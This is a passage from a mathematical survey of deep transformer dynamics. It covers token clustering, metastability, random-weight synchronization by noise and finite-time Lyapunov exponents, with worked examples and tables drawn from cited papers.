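The bound is weak at realistic depth. With 1,000 tokens and equal attention, $c$ is 0.001, so the bound guarantees an inner product of only 0.024 after 12 units of time. The true value is practically 1. The bound is so much lower because it leaves out the pull of the other 998 tokens.

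Li and Altafini state more broadly that, without the MLPs, a transformer whose weights vary from layer to layer tends to a state in which all tokens are equal as depth goes to infinity. They cite earlier work by Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada, among others. The statement must assume some condition on the weights. If all value matrices are zero, attention adds nothing and the tokens never move. If the value matrices shrink fast enough with depth, the tokens can stop before they meet, as in the first row of the table.

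### When the value matrix is not the identity

On the sphere, $V = -I$ makes tokens repel each other, but without normalization it can have the opposite effect, as one can calculate using *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*. In that paper, Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025) omit MLPs and normalization but let the attention weights vary continuously with depth. They prove that the equation for the distribution of tokens has a well-defined solution, and that it correctly describes the limit of many tokens over a finite depth. Neither result implies that the tokens converge.

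They obtain explicit solutions when the tokens follow a Gaussian distribution. Let the mean be zero, $Q$ and $K$ the identity, and $V = \varepsilon I$. Each token attends most to tokens lying in its own direction, so a positive $\varepsilon$ pushes it outward and a negative $\varepsilon$ pulls it back toward the center. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread of the tokens, obeys $d\Sigma/dt = 2\varepsilon\Sigma^2$. The same calculation works if $\varepsilon$ depends on depth. In one dimension, a starting variance of 1 becomes

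$$\Sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 - 2\int_0^t \varepsilon(r)\, dr}.$$

The tokens collapse to a point only if the integral goes to minus infinity, just as the two tokens merged only if their mixing strengths had an infinite sum. If the integral levels off at $-1$, the variance never falls below one third. Collapse is slow. With $\varepsilon$ held at $-0.4$, the standard deviation is still 31% of its initial value at $t = 12$ and 11% at $t = 100$. With $\varepsilon$ held at $0.1$, the variance becomes infinite at $t = 5$. This can happen only in the continuous model, because vectors in a real network stay finite after any finite number of layers.

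For more general matrices, Castin and colleagues prove under certain assumptions that the limiting covariance loses rank. The tokens then flatten onto a lower-dimensional set, where they can still differ from one another. Rank collapse usually refers to the extreme case in which the table of token vectors approaches rank one. Farid notes that Dong and colleagues showed in 2021 that stacks of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs lose rank doubly exponentially with depth. Convergence is doubly exponential if, for example, each layer squares the remaining difference, so that 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001.

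The value matrix can also keep the tokens moving forever. Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers*, study linear attention, which replaces the exponential weight with the inner product $\langle x_i, Ax_j\rangle$, where $A = Q^\top K$. They prove their results in two dimensions, for weights that do not change with depth and starting distributions from a special family. Replacing a token $x_j$ with $-x_j$ does not change its influence on the others, so a cluster here can consist of two groups at opposite points.

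| Matrices | Do the tokens cluster? | Do they come to rest? |
|---|---|---|
| $V = I$; $A$ with positive trace or non-positive determinant | Yes | Yes |
| $A = I$; $V$ symmetric with largest eigenvalue at least 0 | Yes | Yes |
| $A$ diagonal; certain matrices $V$ with two free parameters | Yes | No |
| $A = I$; $V$ with rows $(v_{11}, v_{12})$ and $(-v_{12}, -v_{11})$, where $v_{11} < v_{12}$ | No | No |

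For positive entries, the last $V$ has purely imaginary eigenvalues and turns every direction in the plane, so the tokens could not rest at a common vector even if they started there. Li, Maranzatto and colleagues show that the tokens then oscillate, and that changing the matrices can change the system's long-run behavior (a bifurcation). For some choices of matrices, they extend the results to starting distributions near the special family. Their simulations in higher dimensions and with ordinary exponential attention showed similar behavior, so oscillation does not seem to depend on the simplifications.

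Tokens can therefore fail to merge under constant weights and can merge under changing ones. Li and Altafini's comparison with the power method illustrates both points. They consider layers that share one matrix $F$, the product of the output and value matrices, and prove that the state with all tokens at the principal eigenvector of $F$ attracts nearby states under certain conditions. $F$ must be symmetric with a positive and distinct largest eigenvalue, every token must be able to attend to every other, and the step size must satisfy a condition. When the tokens nearly agree, the attention weights become almost equal and drop out of the calculation, which leaves essentially the power method applied to $F$. If the principal eigenvalues form a complex pair, the tokens instead keep rotating in a plane, as they did in some variants of ALBERT.

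In trained models where each layer has its own $F_l$, Li and Altafini found almost no alignment between the tokens and the principal eigenvector of the product of all these matrices, which is the direction one might expect the tokens to approach. They could produce strong alignment by adding a large term to the last layer's matrix alone, chosen to map every vector onto one line. A single layer can thus align the tokens, up to sign, without any gradual convergence in the layers before it.

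### How long separate clusters can last

In simulations, Geshkovski and colleagues saw tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merged much more slowly. Such a configuration is metastable, meaning it lasts much longer than other changes take but is not permanent. The 2023 work could not explain this theoretically. According to Farid, Geshkovski and colleagues proved in 2024 that several clusters can persist for an exponentially long time before they merge.

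A calculation with two equal clusters shows where the exponential comes from. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be the identity, and let $\gamma$ be the inner product between the clusters. The share of attention that a token gives to the other cluster is $1/(1 + e^{\beta(1-\gamma)})$, and the clusters approach each other according to

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{2(1 - \gamma^2)}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\gamma)}}.$$

At right angles, where $\gamma = 0$, the speed is $2/(1 + e^\beta)$. Raising $\beta$ by 1 makes the clusters almost three times slower.

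Separate tokens behave differently from clusters. For $n$ tokens that all start at right angles to each other, Geshkovski and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{2e^{\beta\gamma}(1 - \gamma)\big((n-1)\gamma + 1\big)}{e^\beta + (n-1)e^{\beta\gamma}},$$

with the same $\gamma$ for every pair. The table gives the time at which $\gamma$ reaches 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, calculated from the two equations.

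| $\beta$ | 1,000 separate tokens | Two equal clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 50 | about 1,100 |

If one layer counts as one unit of time, the two clusters at $\beta = 5$ would still be distinct after 12 layers but would have merged long before layer 100. At $\beta = 10$, they would look permanent in any existing transformer. Each of the 1,000 separate tokens at $\beta = 10$ initially places 96% of its attention on itself. The tokens' inner products stay below 0.1 until about $t = 45$, then rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in about five units. Under the same equation, a 12-layer stack would therefore show almost no movement, and a 60-layer stack would show complete collapse.

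The conversion between layers and time depends on the size of the value matrices, since doubling $V$ makes the tokens move twice as fast. It also matters how the weights change with depth. A pair of clusters that would last for 1,000 layers under one set of weights may merge within a few layers if a later $Q$ and $K$ make them attend to each other. A theorem that proves long lifetimes under constant weights therefore does not guarantee them in a trained network whose weights vary between layers.

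Very long prompts raise another difficulty, because the limits of many tokens and great depth need not agree. According to *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025), earlier approximations of many tokens by a continuous distribution did not hold uniformly in time, so clustering for each finite number of tokens did not imply clustering for the distribution. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, study tokens that start almost evenly spread over the sphere. They prove that, in the limit of many tokens, the system stays near a family of metastable configurations, and that $\beta$ determines their structure, such as how often a pattern repeats around the sphere. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, adds that the choice of normalization changes the speed of contraction, so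 the depth at which clusters merge depends on normalization as well as attention.

### Token alignment in GPT-2

Farid measured how closely the token vectors align in GPT-2, whose smallest version has 12 blocks. He scaled each token's vector to length 1, averaged the vectors over a prompt, and took the length of the average. This length is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction and $1/\sqrt{n}$ if $n$ vectors are at right angles to each other. Its mean over 20 prompts rose from 0.19 to 0.80 across the blocks when the weights were random. In the trained model, the mean started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

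The random network's tokens become more aligned, as the clustering theorems predict, even though the network has MLPs and different weights in every layer. Twelve blocks are enough to produce strong alignment with some weights, so finite depth alone cannot explain why alignment does not build up in the trained model. The trained model's tokens start about as aligned as the random network's tokens end up, and then neither merge nor spread out much.

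Tokens with an alignment of 0.8 can still differ substantially. Squaring this value gives 0.64, the average cosine between token vectors, counting each token with itself. Suppose every token's vector consists of a shared part of length 4 and an individual part of length 3, all at right angles to one another. For a long prompt, the measured alignment is then about 0.8, although 36% of each vector's squared length is specific to its token. The trained model's high alignment could come from a large shared component that is present from the start. Subtracting the average vector before measuring would help to distinguish such a component from a real loss of differences.

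Farid suggests an explanation based on the Kuramoto model, a standard model of oscillators that pull each other into step. For tokens on a circle, with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ the identity and $\beta = 0$, attention gives exactly this model with oscillators that all have the same natural frequency. If the frequencies differ, the oscillators need not meet. For two of them with coupling strength 1 and a frequency difference of 0.5, the angle $\delta$ between them obeys

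$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = 0.5 - \sin\delta,$$

so it settles at 30 degrees. Farid proposes that the learned matrices and the MLPs might oppose synchronization in a similar way, but he has not tested this.

The analogy has a weak point. Oscillators with different frequencies drift apart even if they start together, whereas equal tokens stay equal in every layer of a transformer. Whatever keeps the tokens apart must therefore act on differences that already exist. An MLP can do this by stretching them. If the MLP in the two-token example multiplies the difference by $1 + g_l$ after attention has multiplied it by $1 - 2a_l$, the layer as a whole multiplies it by

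$$(1 - 2a_l)(1 + g_l).$$

With $a_l = 0.1$ and $g_l = 0.25$, the product is exactly 1. Attention alone would leave 7% of the difference after 12 layers, but the complete layers preserve all of it.

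## Random weights and synchronization by noise

Before training, a network's layers usually have independent random weights drawn from one distribution. When we used the weight sequence as the driver in the section on skew products, we had to invent the layers before the first and after the last. With random weights, we can keep drawing layers from the same distribution in both directions, so unshared layers fit the infinite-time theory without arbitrary choices.

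*Random Quadratic Form on a Sphere* (Engel and Shalova, 2026) gives the standard definition of a random dynamical system as a skew product with a random driver $\omega$. Here $\omega$ is the weights of all layers. The shift $\theta$ to the next layer leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the weights vary from layer to layer while their statistics stay the same.

### Growth rates over many random layers

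Suppose each layer multiplies its state by 1/2 or 3/2, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but growth over many layers depends on the average logarithm of the factor, which is $-0.144$. A typical stack therefore shrinks a difference between two states to 18% of its original size after 12 layers and to less than a millionth after 100.

Oseledets' theorem of 1968 extends this to matrices $A_0, A_1, \dots$, which need not commute. It has three conditions:

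- The sequence is stationary, so the probabilities for a run of layers do not depend on where the run starts.
- It is ergodic, meaning that long-run averages are the same for almost every sequence.
- The positive part of $\log \|A_0\|$ has a finite mean, which limits how often very large matrices occur.

Independent draws from one distribution satisfy the first two conditions. With probability one, the limit

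$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \log \|A_{n-1} \cdots A_1 A_0 v\|$$

then exists for every nonzero vector $v$. It can take only a few values, the Lyapunov exponents, which are the same for almost every sequence. All vectors outside some lower-dimensional subspace grow at the largest rate, the top exponent $\lambda_1$. In a nonlinear network, the matrices are the Jacobians along an orbit, so the states must also have a stationary distribution.

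The exponent is a property of the weight distribution, and a single short stack can deviate from it. In the example with factors 1/2 and 3/2, 19% of 12-layer stacks amplify differences even though the exponent is negative, but only 0.3% of 100-layer stacks do.

### Attractors that move with the weights

A random attractor is a compact set $A(\omega)$ that depends on the weights of the earlier layers and that each layer maps onto the corresponding set at the next layer. Engel and Shalova use point attractors, which must attract each fixed starting state but need not attract whole bounded sets at once.

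As shown in the section on pullback attractors, layers with short corrections map the sphere onto itself, so the attractor of all bounded sets is the whole sphere. A point attractor can still be small, because the states that fail to converge depend on the weights, and a state chosen independently of the weights has probability zero of being one of them.

When the weights have stationary statistics, pullback and forward attraction also agree if we only require convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of being further from the attractor than any given distance tends to zero. The last $n$ layers have the same joint distribution as the next $n$, so this chance is the same for pullback and forward attraction. The earlier example, which halves the state before step 0 and doubles it afterwards, doesn't contradict this because its statistics are not stationary.

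If the top exponent is negative, nearby states converge. For smooth random systems on a sphere with a unique stationary distribution, Engel and Shalova recall that the smallest point attractor then consists of finitely many moving points. If there is only one, all starting states converge to the same trajectory, which is called synchronization by noise. A negative exponent alone does not guarantee a single point. For example, if the layers treat $x$ and $-x$ symmetrically, opposite states stay opposite.

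### Order and chaos in networks without skip connections

Poole and colleagues studied convergence in random networks in 2016, using layers that replace their input:

$$x_{l+1} = W_l\, \phi(x_l) + b_l.$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, and the entries of $W_l$ have variance $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the width. In very wide networks, the cosine $c_l$ between the vectors of two inputs follows a fixed rule $c_{l+1} = C(c_l)$ once the vectors' lengths have settled. The rule is autonomous even though every layer has different weights, because it depends only on the distribution of the weights.

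Equal inputs stay equal, so $C(1) = 1$. The slope of $C$ at this point is

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q}\, z)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $q$ is the settled average square of the components. A small squared distance between two inputs is multiplied by $\chi_1$ at every layer. If $\chi_1 < 1$, inputs converge and the network is in the ordered phase. If $\chi_1 > 1$, nearby inputs separate and the phase is chaotic.

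Schoenholz and colleagues added a depth scale. In the ordered phase, $1 - c_l$ eventually shrinks by a factor of $e$ every

$$\xi = \frac{1}{|\ln \chi_1|}$$

layers. They found that training succeeded only up to a depth of a few times the relevant scale. (In the chaotic phase, the slope of $C$ at a different fixed point sets the scale for the cosine.) For $\chi_1 = 0.9$, $\xi$ is 9.5 layers and 28% of a small squared distance remains after 12 layers. For $\chi_1 = 0.99$, $\xi$ is about 100 and 89% remains. Unlike the attractor, which is a single point in both cases, $\xi$ distinguishes a fast stack from a slow one.

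Later researchers applied the idea to transformers and found one transition in how an attention block contracts its tokens and another in how gradients grow. They recommended choosing initial weights at which the two transitions meet, also known as the edge of chaos. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) describe this work in *Homogenized Transformers*.

### Random MLPs without attention

Engel and Shalova leave out attention, biases and the activation function, leaving only a random linear layer and normalization. In the discrete version, layer $l$ adds $\varepsilon S_l x$ to each token vector $x$ and rescales the result to length 1, where $S_l$ is a random symmetric matrix shared by all tokens. In the limit of many small steps, the tokens follow a stochastic differential equation, with each layer corresponding to a time step of $\varepsilon^2$.

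Each token by itself performs a Brownian motion on the sphere, a continuous random walk with no preferred direction. The inner product $Z$ of two tokens obeys

$$dZ = -2Z(1 - Z^2)\,dt + 2(1 - Z^2)\,dB,$$

where $B$ is a one-dimensional Brownian motion. Engel and Shalova prove that $Z$ tends to 1 or $-1$, so any two tokens end up equal or opposite. The random attractor consists of two opposite points, and the result covers any number of tokens.

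We can read off a typical rate by writing $Z = \tanh u$, which turns the equation into $du = 2\tanh(u)\,dt + 2\,dB$. Once $u$ is far from zero, it moves outward at an average speed of 2, so the distance to the nearer of the two configurations shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. (For the circle, Engel and Shalova report an exponent of $-1$ because their calculation there uses noise with half the variance.)

In high dimensions, however, each layer covers little time. If each correction is half as long as the token vector, a layer covers about $1/(4n)$ units of time in $n$ dimensions. With $n = 768$, one unit takes about 3,000 layers, and a 100-layer stack covers 0.03 units. The two-point attractor is then irrelevant to the output of any existing transformer.

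*Random Quadratic Form with random forcing* (Shalova, 2026) adds a random bias of relative size $\gamma$, also the same for all tokens. Any nonzero bias breaks the symmetry between $x$ and $-x$, and all tokens eventually meet at a single moving point. For small $\gamma$, the tokens first gather at two opposite points, and their expected distance from these points falls at least as fast as $e^{-t/2}$, up to an error proportional to $\gamma$. This guaranteed rate is lower than the typical rate of 2 because pairs that converge slowly dominate the average. The two groups then merge at a rate of about $\gamma^2(n-1)/2$.

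In three dimensions with $\gamma = 0.1$, the merging rate is 0.01, so the two groups last for about 100 units of time. The rates of the two stages become equal when $\gamma$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions. If the small-$\gamma$ formula still holds there, the intermediate stage requires a much smaller bias than this in a model of realistic width.

### Random MLPs with fixed attention

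*Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with both attention and a nonlinear MLP. The MLP weights are drawn anew for each layer, while all layers share the same attention weights. Each layer multiplies the attention correction by $T/L$ and the MLP correction by $\sqrt{T/L}$, and normalizes after each step. The larger factor keeps the random MLP corrections from averaging out, as in the section on infinite-depth limits.

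As the number of layers $L$ and the MLP width $m$ grow, the tokens converge to the solution of a stochastic equation on the time interval from 0 to $T$. The mean squared error is at most a constant times $(\log L)/L + 1/m$. In the general bound, this constant grows like $e^{cT^2}$, but synchronization concerns large $T$, so the two results together give no useful guarantee for a stack of ordinary depth.

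Agazzi and colleagues measure clustering with the energy from the previous section, rewritten so that it falls to zero as the tokens merge:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2N^2} \sum_{i,j} \big(e^\beta - e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_j\rangle}\big).$$

They prove that its expected value decays exponentially if the MLP noise is strong enough to overcome any opposing effect of attention. The theorem holds for any number $N$ of tokens and in the limit $N \to \infty$. If the value matrix is the identity and the query-key matrix is a positive multiple of the identity, attention does not oppose clustering.

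The theorem also requires an MLP that is not an odd function, more than three dimensions and a condition on the noise. Let $s$ be the variance of the biases before the activation function plus twice the variance of those after it. For ReLU, the noise condition is then

$$s > \frac{2}{d(d-3)}.$$

Without biases, $s$ is zero, so the theorem does not apply. A very small bias is enough, because in 768 dimensions $s$ only has to exceed about 0.0000034.

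Without attention, the top exponent for ReLU is

$$\lambda_1 = -\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-1}{2}\, s\Big),$$

which is negative even without biases, so the tokens still synchronize, though without the theorem's rate. Agazzi and colleagues simulated this case with 64 tokens in four dimensions, 2,000 layers and $T = 20$. The tokens formed localized clusters. With the hyperbolic tangent, an odd function, the attractor consisted of two points. For ReLU, the exponent in four dimensions is $-1/8$, so about 8% of a small difference remains at $T = 20$. In 768 dimensions the exponent is $-1/1536$, and 100 layers with corrections half as long as the tokens would remove only 3%.

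That number is misleading for tokens that start far apart. Suppose each layer adds a random correction of length $r$ to token vectors of length 1 and then normalizes them. In high dimensions, the correction is almost at right angles to the tokens, so the cosine $c$ between two tokens becomes

$$\frac{c + r^2 k(c)}{1 + r^2},$$

where $k(c)$ is the cosine between their corrections. For a wide ReLU MLP without biases,

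$$k(c) = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c\Big).$$

This follows from the covariance formula of Agazzi and colleagues. The table starts from tokens at right angles and takes $r = 1/2$.

| What each layer adds | Slope of the rule at $c = 1$ | Cosine after 12 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random vector, the same for all tokens | 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ReLU MLP without biases | 1 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
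| Linear layer without biases | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A random ReLU network thus brings distant tokens much closer within 12 layers, even though its top exponent is almost zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even tokens at right angles receive partly similar corrections. The exponent describes only the last phase of convergence, when tokens are very close. In the high-dimensional limit that phase disappears, the slope is exactly 1, and $1 - c$ shrinks like a power of the depth instead of exponentially.

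In all these models, every token receives the same noise, whereas independent noise for each token would keep the tokens apart. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) uses the result on random MLPs to interpret these MLPs as noise that prevents collapse. There, only one token moves while the others stay fixed, so it does not matter whether tokens share their noise. When several tokens move at once, shared noise can cause them to collapse.

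### Random attention

Even without an MLP, attention can expose all tokens to partly the same noise. If tokens attend to similar sources, their attention averages are similar, so a random value matrix pushes the tokens in similar directions. When $n$ unit-length tokens are orthogonal and attention is uniform, their average has length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The shared push is therefore weak at first in long prompts and becomes stronger as the tokens align.

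In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) draw a new random value matrix for every layer, keep the query and key matrices fixed and omit the MLPs. They prove that if the corrections are scaled by $1/\sqrt{L}$ and the random entries are bounded with mean zero, the model converges to a stochastic equation that depends on those entries only through their variance.

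Fedorov and colleagues prove that two tokens can only end up at one common point or at two opposite points. Whether they can end up opposite depends on the dimension and on $\beta$, which controls how strongly attention favors the best match. In earlier models with a fixed identity value matrix, two tokens approach each other from almost every starting position. Fedorov and colleagues also found opposite groups in simulations with more than two tokens, but leave a proof and rates of convergence to future work. On CIFAR-10, starting training with random value matrices gave better final accuracy than starting with the same value matrix in every layer.

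Koubbi and colleagues make all the attention matrices random and independent across layers and heads. Let $\eta$ be the step size, $H$ the number of heads and $\sigma^2$ a bound on the variance of a head's output. Over $L$ layers, the average correction produces a movement of order $\eta L$, and the random deviations from it add a variance of order $\eta^2 L \sigma^2 / H$. As depth grows, the limit is an ordinary differential equation if this variance vanishes, and stochastic if it stays of order one.

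With $\eta = 1/L$ and fixed variance and number of heads, independent layers behave in the limit like one average layer applied repeatedly. Koubbi and colleagues take this as support for using shared weights to approximate trained transformers. But at standard initialization, value matrices have mean zero and are independent of the query and key matrices, so the average layer adds nothing. Training also makes the layers depend on one another, as Koubbi and colleagues point out.

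For Gaussian weights with mean zero, any movement in the limit therefore comes from the noise. Koubbi and colleagues find that tokens can still cluster. How much they cluster depends on the dimension, prompt length and $\beta$, and the paper identifies settings that reduce it.

| Paper | What is random in each layer | Scaling of the random correction | Tokens covered | Long-run result | Proved rate |
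|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and Shalova | Symmetric linear layer | Continuous depth | Any number | Two opposite points | None |
| Shalova | Linear layer and bias | Continuous depth | Any number | Two opposite points, then one | $1/2$, then about $\gamma^2(n-1)/2$ |
| Agazzi and colleagues | MLP | $\sqrt{T/L}$ | Any number | One point | Exponential, under conditions |
| Fedorov and colleagues | Value matrix | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | Two (more in simulations) | One point or two opposite points | None |
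| Koubbi and colleagues | All attention matrices | $\eta$, with several regimes | Any number | Clustering in some regimes | Depends on dimension, prompt length and $\beta$ |

### Networks as iterated function systems

An iterated function system is a collection of maps, one of which is applied at each step, often chosen at random. In *Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound*, Vacher (2026) interprets a single network layer as such a collection. In a ReLU block, each pattern of active and inactive neurons gives a different affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and the current state determines which one applies. In a transformer block, each token would pick one source token at random, with the attention weights as probabilities. The actual block outputs the average over these choices.

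Here the randomness comes from selecting a map within a layer, not from drawing weights for a new layer. For simplicity, Vacher applies the same block repeatedly. He notes that weights could vary with depth, which would enlarge the collection of maps, but the attractor still requires applying the layers indefinitely.

Suppose map $\xi$ stretches distances by at most $c_\xi$, and the system picks it in state $x$ with probability $p_\xi(x)$. The main condition for a unique long-run distribution is

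$$\sup_x \sum_\xi p_\xi(x)\, c_\xi^2 < 1.$$

Vacher's transformer block cannot satisfy this condition. Because it uses the pre-norm design, each of its maps adds a correction of bounded length. Two states that are very far apart stay almost equally far apart, so every $c_\xi$ is at least 1. Requiring contraction only within a limited region would avoid this problem, but the maps would also have to keep states inside that region.

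Unlike the random system, an ordinary network applies the average of the maps. Under Vacher's condition, this average has a single attracting point. He calls such conditions too strong for deterministic networks, because their states would collapse. In one of his experiments, the training data formed two half-circles in the plane, and a small network that selected its maps at random had an attractor resembling them. A version trained with averaging had a single attracting point at zero.

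The approach is more promising for a generator meant to be run repeatedly. If one step changes the distribution of the data by at most $\varepsilon$ and contracts distances between distributions by a factor $c < 1$, the long-run distribution is within $\varepsilon/(1-c)$ of the data distribution. Vacher trained generators to make $\varepsilon$ small. A language model's stack of layers instead has to turn a prompt into a prediction in one pass.

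### Do the results carry over to trained weights?

After training, the weights can no longer be assumed independent and identically distributed across layers. They become dependent because the update to each layer depends on what the others compute, and layer 1 and layer 12 need not have the same distribution. The loss of independence is the smaller problem, since Oseledets' theorem also allows dependent layers if the sequence is stationary and ergodic. Without a common distribution, there are no stationary statistics for extending the stack beyond its first and last layers.

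We can also infer little about trained weights from a conclusion that holds with probability one for random weights, because training selects weights for their behavior. For example, a random stack might almost surely merge its inputs, but training would favor weights that keep useful differences between them. This is consistent with Farid's GPT-2 measurements from the previous section, in which token alignment built up across the blocks with random weights but not in the trained model.

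Complete synchronization would also make the output independent of the prompt. Without attention, the same random maps act on all tokens of all prompts, so a single-point attractor depends only on the weights. This can also happen with attention. If the value matrix is the identity, attention no longer moves tokens once those within each prompt have merged. Each prompt's cluster then moves under the MLP noise like a single token, and clusters from different prompts merge too. If the attractor consists of two opposite points, each token can still carry at most one bit of information, given by the point it approaches.

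The theorems are more useful for choosing initial weights. A network is hard to train when its inputs have become nearly indistinguishable, and Koubbi and colleagues regard avoiding this collapse as a precondition for learning useful features. The weights really are random and independent at initialization, so the remaining question is how much the states converge within the actual number of layers. Training then changes the weights, so the growth rates of the trained network have to be measured.

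## Measuring growth and attraction over a finite number of layers

A trained network has a fixed number of layers with known weights, so we can compute how much it amplifies a small disturbance without taking any limit. After $K$ layers, a small change $\delta$ in an input $x$ has become $M\delta$, where $M$ is the product of the layers' Jacobians along the trajectory of $x$:

$$M = J_{K-1} \cdots J_1 J_0.$$

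The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma_1(M).$$

Here $\sigma_1(M)$ is the largest singular value of $M$, the greatest factor by which $M$ lengthens any vector. The other singular values give further exponents in the same way. Oseledets' exponents are the same for almost every sequence of random layers, but $\lambda$ depends on the input and on $K$. With an exponent of 0.1, the fastest-growing disturbance becomes 3.3 times as long after 12 layers and 22,000 times as long after 100.

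### Why single layers mislead

Consider two linear layers:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As with the alternating layers in the first section, each matrix passes the eigenvalue test (its only eigenvalue is 0.5), but their product $AA^\top$ has an eigenvalue of about 4.49. This happens because $A$ is non-normal, meaning it has no full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. Such a matrix can lengthen some vectors even if all its eigenvalues are small. For example, $A$ takes $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$, which is about twice as long.

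| Layers | Largest growth, $A$ repeated | Largest growth, $A$ and $A^\top$ alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 4.49 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 20.1 |
| 12 | 0.012 | 8,150 |

Applying $A$ repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector, as in the earlier two-token example, because the second coordinate influences the first but not the reverse. Alternating $A$ with $A^\top$ creates a feedback loop in which each coordinate influences the other. Causal attention prevents such a loop between two tokens, but it can occur between coordinates of a single token's vector.

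Singular values of single layers can also be misleading. The diagonal matrices with entries (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2) each double the length of vectors along one axis, but applying both shrinks every vector to a fifth of its length. The product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper bound on $\sigma_1(M)$. The stack reaches this bound if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most.

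*Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) applies a bound of this kind to gradients, which pass backwards through the transposed Jacobians. Since $M$ and $M^\top$ have the same singular values, the same exponent limits growth in both directions. If the derivative of each layer's correction has norm at most 0.5, the bound allows growth by a factor of 130 over 12 layers and $4 \times 10^{17}$ over 100. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that norm-based bounds can be too cautious.

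### Computing the exponent

For a small network, we can multiply the Jacobians and compute the singular values directly. For the prompt in the first section, whose state had 768,000 numbers, $M$ would have about 590 billion entries. We can avoid storing it by choosing a vector $v$, computing $Mv$ layer by layer, and then applying $M^\top$ to the result by backpropagation. Repeating these two steps and rescaling the vector each time is the power method for $M^\top M$. The vector converges to the input direction that grows most, and the rescaling factor converges to $\sigma_1(M)^2$.

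Running the network twice on slightly different inputs is easier, but it measures the growth of only one disturbance. Suppose $M$ acts on 768 dimensions and has one singular value of 10 and 767 of 0.1. A random disturbance then typically shrinks to 37% of its length, even though one direction grows tenfold.

For long products, *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) points to algorithms that use the QR decomposition. These algorithms carry perpendicular vectors through the layers, make them perpendicular again after each layer, and average the logarithms of the stretching factors. Over a few layers, the averages can be far from the exponents defined above. For the single layer $A$, starting from the coordinate axes, this procedure gives $-0.69$ for both averages, while the exponents are $0.75$ and $-2.14$.

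### Attraction over a fixed number of layers

The usual definition of stability does not help here. It requires that trajectories stay close for all later time if they start close enough. Karrasch (2011) points out in *Linearization of Hyperbolic Finite-Time Processes* that this holds over a finite interval under very general assumptions. Every stack of continuous layers is stable in this sense, including the one that amplifies disturbances 8,150 times.

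In his doctoral thesis, Rasmussen (2005) instead compares distances at the start and the end. Let $B_\eta$ be the ball of radius $\eta$ around the starting state $x_0$ of a trajectory. The trajectory attracts over $K$ layers if

$$\limsup_{\eta \to 0}\ \frac{1}{\eta}\, \operatorname{dist}\big(\Phi(K, 0)(B_\eta),\, x_K\big) < 1.$$

If the layers are differentiable, they map a tiny ball of radius $\eta$ to approximately an ellipsoid whose longest half-axis is $\sigma_1(M)\,\eta$. The condition then becomes $\sigma_1(M) < 1$, or equivalently $\lambda(x_0) < 0$. A trajectory repels if the image of each tiny ball contains a ball that is larger by some fixed factor, which requires all singular values of $M$ to exceed 1. If some are above 1 and others below, the trajectory neither attracts nor repels. Rasmussen's definition also covers compact sets that the layers map forward, and it requires no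 layers before the first or after the last.

We can try it on the earlier stack whose layers add $(x - x^3)/2$, which sends positive states toward 1 and negative states toward $-1$. Each layer has derivative $1.5 - 1.5x^2$, so it amplifies small differences near 0 and shrinks them near $\pm 1$. Along the trajectory that starts at 0.1, a small difference grows to 4.8 times its original size after five layers, then shrinks to 1.8 times after seven and 0.18 times after eight. The trajectory is therefore repelling over the first seven layers but attracting over the first eight.

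The trajectory that stays at 0 repels at every depth, and after 12 layers it has amplified small differences by a factor of 130. By then, every trajectory that starts between $-1$ and 1 but more than about 0.02 from zero attracts. It is typical for many trajectories to attract, because if $\sigma_1(M) < 1$ for one starting state, then by continuity the same holds for all nearby states. The definition therefore does not single out one attracting trajectory. For this reason, Giesl and Rasmussen study whole regions of attraction in *Areas of attraction for nonautonomous differential equations on finite time intervals*.

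### Splitting disturbances into shrinking and growing ones

A useful classifier shrinks some differences between inputs and amplifies others. The classical notion for this is an exponential dichotomy, which splits all disturbances into two complementary subspaces. In the first, lengths satisfy

$$\|\delta_t\| \le C e^{-\alpha (t-s)} \|\delta_s\| \qquad \text{for } s \le t,$$

with fixed $\alpha > 0$ and $C \ge 1$. In the second, the corresponding bound holds backwards in time, which forces growth.

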